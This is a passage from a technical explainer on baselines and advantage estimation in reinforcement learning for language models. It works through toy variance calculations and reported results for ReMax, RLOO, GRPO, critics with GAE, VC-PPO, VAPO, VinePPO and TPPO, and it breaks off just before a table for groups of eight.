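Adding a constant to one of two quantities doesn't change their covariance, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the true gradient alone. It does not leave the REINFORCE estimate alone. In the two-token example, the total variance of the estimate would go from 0.164 to about 49.6, all because of an arbitrary choice of zero point. A covariance needs centring on only one side to be unbiased, and the score arrives already centred. That is why REINFORCE works without a baseline and from a single response. Centring the reward too is optional as far as bias goes, and its only effect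 is on the variance. (Han and Hu developed this view for responses sampled from another policy, where common corrections can leave the score with a non-zero mean.)

### The two-token example with a constant baseline

With baseline b, the estimate for the first logit is 0.4(1 − b) if the first token is A and 0.6b if it is B. These average to 0.24 whatever b is. The spread depends heavily on b:

| Baseline | Variance, first logit | Variance, second logit | Total |
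|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain REINFORCE) | 0.0384 | 0.1260 | 0.1644 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.0588 | 0.0588 |
| 0.493 | 0.0021 | 0.0528 | 0.0549 |
| 0.6 (the mean reward) | 0.0096 | 0.0504 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.0864 | 0.0840 | 0.1704 |

With a baseline of b = 0.4, both outcomes give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.24 for the first logit, so a single response gives the true slope. For the second logit, variance is lowest when the baseline equals the mean reward, 0.6. A baseline of 0.493 minimizes the total variance across both logits, reducing it to a third of that of plain REINFORCE, so a batch a third of the size would give an equally accurate gradient. A baseline of 1 gives slightly more total variance than no baseline.

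Almost all the noise that remains with a baseline of 0.493 comes from the second token, which has no effect on the reward. No constant baseline can bring that token's variance below 0.0504, because the reward still varies with the first token and that variation multiplies the second token's score. A baseline that depends on the first token could remove this noise entirely, which is the idea behind a learned value function.

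### The best constant

The variance is the expected squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of the true gradient. Only the first part depends on b:

E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] = E[R² ‖S‖²] − 2b · E[R ‖S‖²] + b² · E[‖S‖²]

This is a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[R ‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]

So b* is an average of the rewards, with each response weighted by its squared score length. An error in the baseline is multiplied by the score, so it matters most for responses with long scores. In the example, the score for the first logit is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. B's reward of 0 therefore gets extra weight, which lowers the best baseline for that logit from the mean reward of 0.6 to 0.4. For both logits together, the best baseline is 0.222/0.45, or 0.493.

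Greensmith and colleagues derived the optimal baseline for general decision processes and showed that the popular choice, the average reward, can be suboptimal. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, had already shown how much a poor choice costs. The variance under any baseline is the optimal variance plus a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline. For a constant baseline and one response, that is

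Var(b) = Var(b*) + (b − b*)² · E[‖S‖²]

Estimation error in an independent baseline adds variance to the gradient estimate but no bias, and the same formula gives the amount. If we estimated the mean reward in the example from eight earlier, independent responses, the baseline would have a variance of 0.24/8 = 0.03. This would add 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.0135 to the total of 0.060.

Using the mean reward as a baseline can produce more variance than using no baseline. Suppose the model makes a single choice between A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0, and already picks A with probability 0.9. The mean reward is 0.9, but the optimal baseline is 0.1. The variance of the gradient estimate is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the mean reward, sixty-four times as much, because the rare B now gives an estimate of 0.81 when the true gradient is 0.09.

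The mean reward is usually closer to the optimal baseline when responses are long. If we extend the two-token example to a thousand tokens, 999 of which don't affect the reward, b* rises from 0.493 to 0.5998. The scores of those 999 tokens are unrelated to the reward, so they move the weighted average towards the ordinary one. The mean reward is then a nearly optimal baseline. It is exactly optimal whenever the squared score length is uncorrelated with the reward.

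Han and Hu doubt that this condition holds for language models. They argue that squared score length grows with the number of tokens and that longer responses tend to earn more, so the best baseline should usually be above the mean. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time, and the squared score length is 300 for correct responses and 100 for wrong ones. Then b* is 0.75 and the mean is 0.5. The expected squared length of the gradient estimate is 150 without a baseline, 50 with the mean and 37.5 with b*. The mean gives most of the possible reduction, although it leaves a third more than b* does. If the ratio of squared score lengths were ten to one, the mean would leave about three times as much as b*. Han and Hu add that b* differs from prompt to prompt, so no single number is optimal across a training set, and estimating it for each prompt takes several responses.

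### A running average

The cheapest baseline is a running average of past rewards, which the code nudges towards each new reward after using it:

b ← b + η(R − b)

A running-average baseline is weak because it uses the same number for every prompt. Suppose the model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The running average settles near 0.5, and the average squared advantage is 0.25 on both kinds of prompt. With each prompt's own success rate as the baseline, it would be 0.09. Under the shared average, training raises the probability of nearly every sampled response to an easy prompt and lowers the probability of nearly every sampled response to a hard one. The effect of the baseline's error averages out over many samples, so it adds noise to the gradient without biasing it.

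### The greedy response as a yardstick

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, get a separate baseline for each prompt from the model itself. The model writes one response by sampling and another, ȳ, by taking the most probable token at every step. The reward of this greedy response is the baseline. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes out the resulting estimator, which for one prompt is

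ĝ = (R(x, y) − R(x, ȳ)) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

The greedy response depends on the prompt and the weights but not on what the model happened to sample, so the estimate stays unbiased.

ReMax suits rewards from a reward model particularly well. Such a model is trained only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the training loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and could differ between prompts. Subtracting the greedy response's score cancels any such offset. Li and colleagues tested ReMax with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on a dataset of human preferences. They found that plain REINFORCE had much noisier gradients than ReMax and reached lower rewards. Their plot shows gradient norm, which mixes signal with noise, so it is indirect evidence about variance.

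The method also doesn't need the second network that PPO trains, which is similar in size to the policy. Dropping that network saved about 46% of GPU memory with a seven-billion-parameter model, and training ran about 1.6 times as fast.

ReMax is less well suited to rewards of 0 or 1, because the greedy response then gives a baseline of exactly 0 or 1. In the two-token example, the greedy response AB earns 1, so ReMax would use a baseline of 1. The table above shows that this gives a total variance of 0.1704, more than with no baseline. Li and colleagues give theoretical support for variance reduction, but no such result can cover every policy and reward. ReMax also has to generate an extra response, which provides a baseline but no gradient of its own. They estimate that this takes no more than about ten seconds per response for models below seven billion parameters, but it takes much longer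 for reasoning models that write many thousands of tokens.

### Remembering how each prompt went

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running success rate for every prompt in the training set, so that one response per prompt is enough. For rewards of 0 or 1, the tracker holds two discounted counts, α for successes and β for failures. After a reward r it updates them to

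α ← λα + r and β ← λβ + (1 − r)

and its estimate of the success rate is v = α/(α + β). The factor λ makes old results fade. It falls as the policy moves further from the version that last answered this prompt, with distance measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). In the experiments λ stayed between 0.875 and 0.96, a memory of roughly 8 to 25 results.

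Suppose α and β are both 4, so v is 0.5, and the next response succeeds. With λ = 0.875, the counts become 4.5 and 3.5, and v rises to 0.5625. The advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It uses the old estimate because the new one already includes the reward it would be compared with. If the policy has improved since the last visit, the old estimate may be out of date, but by the formula above this only increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

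Before training, Xu and Ding sample eight responses for every prompt to initialise the tracker. They report early instability and a worse final result without this step. They also normalise the advantages over the whole batch and sample prompts more often when v is near 0.5.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter, and compared the tracker with GRPO, which takes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt. Both methods used 2,048 responses per round. The tracker used one response to each of 2,048 prompts, and GRPO used eight responses to each of 256 prompts. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, a majority vote over 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with the tracker and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% with the tracker and 55.7% with GRPO, and on AIME 2024 GRPO was ahead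 by 2.7 points. The methods also differ in how they choose prompts and normalise advantages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the baseline.

In an ablation on AIME 2025, accuracy dropped sharply without the tracker. The ablated method still subtracts the batch's average reward from every response's reward, which makes it much like the shared running average. Xu and Ding attribute the drop to differences in difficulty between prompts, which a shared average can't account for. They also found that the variance of the advantages was nearly 50% lower than that of the raw rewards. This is encouraging, but a gradient's variance also depends on the scores. For the same reason, the true success rate is the variance-minimising baseline they describe only when squared score length and reward are uncorrelated.

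### A different baseline at every position

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, try to put the variance-minimising weights into practice and to vary them along the response. (Yingru Li is the first author here; Ziniu Li, who led the work on ReMax, is a co-author.) They need several responses per prompt, but they don't count them equally. With S_j for the score of token j, the "realised energy" of a response up to position t is

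W_t = ‖S_1‖² + ‖S_2‖² + … + ‖S_t‖²

and the baseline at position t is the average reward weighted by realised energy:

B_t = E[R · W_t] / E[W_t]

Suppose a group contains one correct response with reward 1 and one wrong response with reward 0. At position 50, the correct response has an energy of 2 and the wrong one has 6, so B is 2/8 = 0.25 and the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. By position 200, both have an energy of 10, so B is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Tokens in the same response can therefore get different advantages even though the response has only one reward.

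Computing ‖S_t‖² exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token. Li and colleagues replace it with the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits, d − p, which the forward pass already provides:

ŵ_t = 1 − 2π_θ(y_t | s_t) + Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t)²

For the toy vocabulary with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the squared length of d − p is 0.18 if the model samples "yes", 1.02 for "no" and 1.33 for "maybe". In the last matrix of the network, the size of the gradient is the length of d − p times the length of the hidden state, which a normalisation step in modern transformers keeps roughly constant. The paper assumes that the gradient also stays proportional to the length of d − p in all the layers below. The measurement by Yang, Luo and colleagues in the previous section gives this assumption some support, because the gradient norm over all weights roughly followed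 1 minus the token's probability.

The experiments used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Qwen3-8B-Base answered in a single turn, and Qwen2.5-7B could run Python code over as many as five turns. Every method had the same settings, with 16 responses per prompt, at most 8,192 tokens each and no KL penalty. The scores are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Method | Single turn, AIME 2024 | Single turn, AIME 2025 | Python, AIME 2024 | Python, AIME 2025 |
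|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.35 | 25.31 | 27.60 | 18.54 |
| OPO, weights from length | 35.31 | 27.29 | 29.90 | 20.83 |
| One energy-weighted baseline per prompt | 33.13 | 30.10 | 30.63 | 21.15 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.29 | 30.31 | 41.46 | 28.13 |

These are the best scores each run reached during training, so they don't show that most runs eventually collapsed, with a sudden surge in the gradient norm followed by a fall in accuracy. In the runs with Python, most of the competing methods collapsed within about 100 steps. The Optimal Token Baseline kept training stably, and much of its lead in those runs probably comes from the extra useful steps. In the single-turn runs on AIME 2025, one energy-weighted baseline per prompt did almost as well as the Optimal Token Baseline.

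With 4 responses per prompt, the method performed as well as it did with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in the single-turn setting and 68% fewer with Python. Generating one-eighth as many responses would save 87.5% of the tokens if everything else were equal, so the runs with 4 responses must have used more steps or prompts, or longer responses.

The results also bear on Han and Hu's argument about length. Li and colleagues found that responses of the same length differed widely in energy and that, within a group, longer responses could have *less* of it. A long response made mostly of confident tokens has little energy. When they put length in place of the logit-based weights, training collapsed early. The correlation between reward and squared score length is what moves b* away from the mean, and length seems to be an unreliable guide to it. (These energies are estimates from the logits,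 however, and so are the weights that go into the paper's measurements of gradient variance.)

### What the Optimal Token Baseline doesn't guarantee

In theory, B_t is an average over all possible responses, so it doesn't depend on the current token and introduces no bias. In practice, the code computes it from a group of G responses that includes the one being updated. Li and colleagues put the resulting bias at order 1/G and regard it as negligible, like that of a plain group average.

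A plain average that includes the response's own reward multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G but doesn't change its direction, so a larger learning rate can undo the bias. The energy weights also depend on the sampled token, so they can change the gradient's direction. In the two-token example with groups of two, the expected updates to the first and second logits are 0.12 and 0 with a plain average, and 0.111 and −0.004 with energy weights. The irrelevant second token therefore drifts slightly towards B with energy weights. The drift is small in this example and shrinks as groups grow, but the method's largest promised savings are for groups of four.

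The baseline proposed by Li and colleagues is also optimal only under an approximation. The exact variance-minimising baseline for each position depends on the inner products between different tokens' scores, and computing these would require storing a full gradient for every token. They instead assume that the gradients of tokens in the same response point in broadly similar directions, and fold the inner products into the energy. Read literally, this assumption conflicts with the zero-mean property, which makes the inner product of two tokens' scores average exactly zero when the model samples from its current policy. Inner products weighted by reward can still have a non-zero average, so the approximation may be partly justified. The experiments also give it some support, since accumulated energy consistently did better than each token's energy alone.

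A further step drops the energy of tokens after position t. If that future energy is about the same for every response in the group, the paper's own algebra gives a baseline that mixes the energy-weighted average with the plain average. The energy-weighted part has a share of

(average energy so far) / (average total energy)

which is close to zero at the start of a response and reaches 1 at the end. The method uses the energy-weighted part alone throughout, so it departs furthest from its own derivation in the early tokens. Li and colleagues justify leaving out future energy on the ground that nobody knows it when the model chooses token t. But training computes the baseline after the responses are finished, and an average over all possible responses is free of bias whether or not it includes energy from later tokens.

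## What does a learned value function add, and what does it cost?

The value function, which gives the expected final reward from a prefix, is the natural baseline that varies with the prefix. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it.

### Values and advantages

For a reward that comes only at the end of a response, the definitions are

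V(s_t) = E[R | s_t]

Q(s_t, a) = E[R | s_t, a]

A(s_t, a) = Q(s_t, a) − V(s_t)

V is the average reward over everything the current policy might write after the prefix s_t. If the reward is 0 or 1, V is the probability that a continuation succeeds. Q, from the policy gradient theorem, is the same average after token a is added to the prefix. The difference A = Q − V is the advantage of token a.

Appending a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, so Q(s_t, y_t) equals V(s_{t+1}), and

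A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A token's true advantage is therefore the change in expected reward it causes. For the last token, Q is the reward R, so the advantage is R − V(s_T). If we sum the advantages over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V(s_1), the response's reward minus the prompt's average reward.

In the running example, V is 0.6 at the start, 1 after an A and 0 after a B. The first token's advantage is therefore 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, and the second token's advantage is zero whichever token is sampled. Multiplying each advantage by its score gives an estimate for the first logit of 0.16 after an A and 0.36 after a B. The expected value is 0.24, the true slope. The estimate for the second logit is always 0. The total variance is 0.0096, compared with 0.0549 for the best constant baseline and 0.1644 for plain REINFORCE. If we add 998 more irrelevant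 tokens, the variance stays at 0.0096, but it would be about 50 if we subtracted the mean reward instead.

Real solutions also contain many steps that hardly matter. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated the probability of success at points along solutions to competition mathematics problems and found that most reasoning steps left this probability almost unchanged. A few steps change it a great deal. In a response that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine in *TPPO*, the model correctly derives sin²x = 0 but then claims that x = 0 is the only solution. That claim lowered the estimated probability of success by 0.992. A method that gives every token the same advantage can't single out the claim within that response.

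### How a critic learns

To build a critic, developers usually copy the starting policy, or the reward model if there is one, and swap the layer that outputs logits for one that outputs a single number. They then train it on the sampled responses to minimise the squared error

(V_φ(s_t) − R)²

averaged over all positions, where φ stands for the critic's weights. Every prefix of a response gets the same target, R. This might seem to teach the critic that all prefixes are equally good, but the same prefix can lead to different rewards. For a given prefix s, the derivative of the expected error is 2(V_φ(s) − E[R | s]), which is zero only when the prediction equals the average reward. In the running example, 60% of responses earn 1, so the best prediction at the start is 0.6. All the responses that begin with A earn 1, so the best prediction after A is 1.

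That argument assumes plenty of data for each prefix. In a long response almost every prefix is unique, so the critic gets only one training target for it, a 0 or 1, and has to generalise from similar text. The correct values also change whenever the policy does. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's so that the critic can keep up with these changes.

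The extra network, called the critic, takes a lot of memory and computation. For a seven-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its optimiser at 112 GB. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates that a critic roughly doubles memory and computation. It adds that sparse or binary rewards give the critic noisy targets.

### Generalised advantage estimation

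Training code can subtract the critic's prediction V(s_t) from the reward as a baseline. Errors in V(s_t) then add noise to the gradient but no bias. The code can also replace the final reward with V(s_{t+1}), which removes the noise from everything the model writes later. However, the error in V(s_{t+1}) depends on the token the model has just chosen, so it biases the gradient.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used it to train simulated robots to walk. It starts from the temporal-difference error

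δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t (zero until the last token, then R), γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the value after the end of the response counts as zero. If we add k of these errors in a row, multiplying each by one more factor of γ, the values in between cancel:

δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) δ_{t+k−1} = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

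This k-step estimate uses k tokens of the actual response and relies on the critic for the rest. GAE averages the estimates for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. The error δ_{t+l} occurs in every estimate with k larger than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l. The average is therefore

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

up to the last token.

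A discount γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, because it shrinks a reward n tokens away to γⁿR and so favours finishing early. A λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is wrong. Language-model training commonly sets γ = 1, as Yang and colleagues note, and the rest of this section does the same.

At λ = 1 the sum collapses to R − V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is. At λ = 0 only V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) remains (or R − V(s_T) at the last token). To see what a bad critic does, suppose that in the running example it predicts 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B, so it greatly underestimates how much the first token matters. The true slope is 0.24:

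| λ | Average estimate, first logit | Variance, first logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.230 | 0.0088 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.0096 |

At λ = 0 the estimate has almost no variance, but it averages only one-fifth of the true gradient. If the critic swapped the values after A and B, the average would be −0.048 and training would make the good token less likely. For the second token, the advantage estimate is R − V(s_2) at every λ. Its product with the score still averages zero but now has a variance of 0.032 instead of zero.

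### Why λ = 0.95 is dangerous in a long response

λ = 0.95 does little damage in the table because the reward is only one step away. For a token n positions before the last one, we can rearrange GAE as

Â_t = (1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(n−1) V(s_{t+n})] + λⁿR − V(s_t)

The first two terms form a weighted average of later predictions and the final reward. With λ = 0.95 and n = 100, the reward's weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, and the critic's predictions account for the other 99.4%. A thousand tokens from the end, the reward's weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

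*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical lengths of around 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the actual outcome barely affects the advantage of any token before the last hundred or so. This would be harmless if the critic were exact, because a mistake would already show up in the values of the next few prefixes. But if the critic is poor, updates to the early tokens have almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

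The same decay can affect the critic. PPO code often builds the critic's training targets with the same λ, so the targets at early positions depend mainly on the critic's own later predictions.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with standard PPO, using λ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model. Responses quickly became much shorter, and accuracy fell.

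They trace part of the collapse to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore start too low and rise along the response, which inflates the advantages of early tokens. The GAE formula may explain why this would shorten responses. Their verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the critic predicts −2 at an early prefix and its predictions rise by 0.001 per token, a token that continues the response gets an advantage of about 0.02, from the rise over roughly the next twenty tokens. A token that ends the response there with a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 − (−2) = 1.

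Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. First, before training the policy, they freeze it, sample responses from it and train the critic on the plain final rewards (value pretraining). Second, they keep λ at 0.95 for the policy's advantages but set it to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches every position undiminished. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO up to 41.9%. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop at 150 steps.

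They also varied the policy's λ with the critic's fixed at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. In the best run, with λ at 0.99, a reward a thousand tokens away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the updates to early tokens in long responses depended almost entirely on the critic's estimates. This run still beat the unbiased setting, λ = 1, by 12 points, which suggests that the pretrained critic's estimates were useful, at least on this one small set of problems.

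However, their claim that any value function can go into the policy's GAE without adding bias doesn't hold. Their derivation rightly drops the subtracted V(s_t), but the estimate still contains the predictions for later prefixes, which caused the bias in the table above.

The later VAPO recipe, from the same company, ByteDance, makes the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

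This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE's lookahead is then roughly the next 5% of the response, whatever its length. The reward's weight at the first token is still only about two billionths, so the method relies less on the critic near the end of a response but still relies on it almost entirely at the beginning.

VAPO reached 60% on AIME 2024 with a Qwen2.5-32B model, averaged over 32 attempts. Standard PPO scored 5%, and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that has no critic, had an earlier reported score of 50%. Removing value pretraining alone lowered VAPO's score to 11%, removing separate λ values alone lowered it to 33%, and removing the length-dependent λ alone lowered it to 45%. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60–61%.

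These ablations are strong evidence that a badly trained critic ruins PPO on long responses. They don't show that a good critic is better than a group average, because no run replaced the critic with a group average while keeping the rest of VAPO, which includes a supervised loss on correct responses among other changes. Yue and colleagues point out that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier system that kept a critic but used the plain final reward, only matched the methods without a critic.

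### Sampling continuations instead

We can restart language generation from any prefix, a convenience that most reinforcement learning settings lack. VinePPO uses this to do without a critic. It feeds a prefix back to the policy, samples K continuations and takes their average reward as the prefix's value. The experiments used K = 9. Each reasoning step's advantage was the value after the step minus the value before it, and every token in the step shared that advantage.

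The estimate is unbiased for any K, because the expected reward of a fresh continuation from a prefix is the value being estimated. But it is noisy. When the true success probability is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. The method also requires a lot of generation. A response of ten equal steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about fifty times as many tokens as the response if each is about as long as the text it replaces.

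Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on two mathematics datasets, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for PPO and changed only the value estimates for VinePPO, so this comparison isolates the critic's effect much better than VAPO's does. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several other methods. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and about two-thirds with the larger.

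They also checked the critic directly by comparing its predictions with values estimated from 256 continuations per prefix. By the end of training, 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of these values, while 70–90% of VinePPO's estimates were that close throughout training. In a harder test, the critic had to identify the highest-value step among five sampled from the same prefix, and its accuracy was close to random guessing for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in rewards. Much of that probably comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which is useful for a baseline but doesn't help compare steps within the same solution.

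The tests used fairly short solutions, and sampling from every step of a 20,000-token response would take much more computation. Zhang cautions that feeding the text back in does not restore the exact internal state of the original generation, which can add noise to the estimates. He recommends measuring that noise by repeating identical branches.

### Do critics track changes in value?

TPPO, from October 2026, keeps the critic and changes how it forms its predictions. Wang and colleagues first tested a standard PPO critic on Qwen3-8B-Base. They estimated values at nine points along each response, using 128 continuations per point. The critic predicted the direction of each change correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. For the false claim about sin²x = 0, the probability of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. This critic learned from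 the full final reward, so the decay that Yuan and colleagues identified can't explain these errors.

Their alternative uses Bayes' rule. Write the probability of success as odds, V/(1 − V). When the model adds a token, the odds are multiplied by

P(token | prefix, success) / P(token | prefix, failure)

If V is 0.5 and the token is twice as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in those that fail, the odds of success go from 1 to 2 and V rises to 0.667. These changes are additive in the logarithm of the odds, so the TPPO critic outputs an increment at each position, sums the increments so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the final outcome alone, with a cross-entropy loss, and needs no extra samples.

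All the methods below trained on the same problems with eight responses per prompt. Scores are average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group average | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | Standard critic | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO, re-run | Critic, with λ set by length | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | One predicted success rate per prompt | 35.6 | 38.0 |
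| TPPO | Critic that sums increments | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The gains in accuracy are large, but it is less clear that better tracking causes them. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained only the critics, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. Some disagreement with the sampled values is unavoidable because they are noisy too, but even on the clearer changes TPPO's critic reached only 53.9%. The main experiments also used λ = 1, where a wrong critic adds variance but no bias (leaving aside the effects of PPO's clipping), so the benefit should come mostly from lower variance.

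TPPO's advantages also had the same sign as those computed from sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. At λ = 1 the advantage is R − V, so with a reward of 0 or 1 its sign depends only on R as long as V lies strictly between 0 and 1. TPPO's output always does, whereas a standard critic's output is unbounded, so this measure can improve even if the critic tracks values no better. An ablation is more persuasive. Giving the standard critic bounded outputs and the cross-entropy loss improved on PPO but still did worse than TPPO.

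### Can anyone train a reliable critic?

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team leave critics out of their analysis because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models by general and scalable methods. They base this on experience and report no experiment with a critic, but they used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours for the paper's training runs with a 30-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate the literature, while estimates that build on a critic's later predictions remain largely unexplored.

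ByteDance's results are evidence against the strong version of the claim, that reliable critics may be impossible, since a 32-billion-parameter model trained well with λ below 1 and most of its tokens dependent on the critic. They are less evidence against the weaker version, which is about whether such methods work in general. When Wang and colleagues re-ran VAPO on two smaller models, it did worse than plain PPO on one and about the same on the other. This may not be a fair replication, because they mention using the length-dependent λ and the supervised loss but not value pretraining, the component whose removal hurt most in the original. But if a critic needs that much care to work at all, the Qwen team's complaint about generality has some merit.

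TPPO is the best evidence so far that a simpler repair might be enough, because it beat GRPO by 6 to 7 points in a shared set-up and improved on PPO in coding tasks. It has only been tested on models of up to nine billion parameters and with rewards of 0 or 1, and its advantage varies. On Llama 3.2 3B, TPPO scored 19.9% and GRPO 19.0%.

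## What changes when the baseline is the average of a group of responses?

If training samples several responses to each prompt, their average reward can serve as the baseline, so no critic is needed. The baseline is specific to the prompt and comes from the current policy. Every response in the group also contributes its own gradient, unlike the greedy response in ReMax. However, the method doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, because every token in a response gets the same advantage.

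### Leaving a response out of its own average

Han and Hu credit the leave-one-out baseline to Kool and colleagues (2019). Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) recommended it for training language models on human preferences, and it usually goes by the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). For response i in a group of G, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses:

b_i = (R_1 + … + R_G − R_i) / (G − 1)

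The other responses are independent of response i once the prompt is fixed, so this baseline leaves the gradient unbiased.

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group, R̄. This average includes R_i, so it isn't independent of response i. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that the damage is only a constant factor. The group's total reward is R_i + (G − 1)b_i, so

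R̄ = (R_i + (G − 1)b_i) / G

R_i − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G) · (R_i − b_i)

The factor is 0.5 for groups of two, 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.98 for groups of 64. It is the same for every response at a given group size, so a higher learning rate compensates for it.

GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433.

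| Rule | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.33 | −1 |
| Subtract the group mean | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO (also divide by the standard deviation) | 0.58 | −1.73 |

(PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by G − 1 instead of G. It would be 0.5 here, for advantages of 0.5 and −1.5.)

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the RLOO estimate as an average over all pairs of responses in the group. With S_i for the score of the whole response i, each pair contributes

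½ (R_i − R_j)(S_i − S_j)

When rewards are 0 or 1, a pair of responses contributes to the update only if one is right and the other is wrong. It then pushes the weights towards making the right response more likely and the wrong one less likely. Three of the six pairs in the example do this.

### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

The division can't be absorbed into the learning rate, because the standard deviation σ differs between prompts. If k of the G responses are correct, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean gives a prompt the update

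σ² · (S̄₊ − S̄₋)

where S̄₊ and S̄₋ are the average scores of its correct and wrong responses. Dividing by σ leaves σ · (S̄₊ − S̄₋). In a group of eight with mixed rewards, σ runs from 0.33 (one response differs from the rest) to 0.5 (an even split), so the division multiplies updates by between 2 and 3. In a group of 64 it can multiply them by 8.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the average effect for rewards of 0 or 1. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers this prompt correctly. In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is

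∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of arcsin √p is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the training prompts, whereas RLOO maximises the average of p. Going from 0% to 10% correct on a prompt adds 0.64 to 2 arcsin √p, as does going from 90% to 100%, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.20.

Davis and Recht also give an exact result for finite groups. Suppose s of the other G − 1 responses are correct, and let φ_s be the advantage that a response would get for being correct minus the advantage it would get for being wrong. The expected update is ∇p times a weight, which is the average of φ_s when s follows a binomial distribution with success probability p. For groups of eight, this gives:

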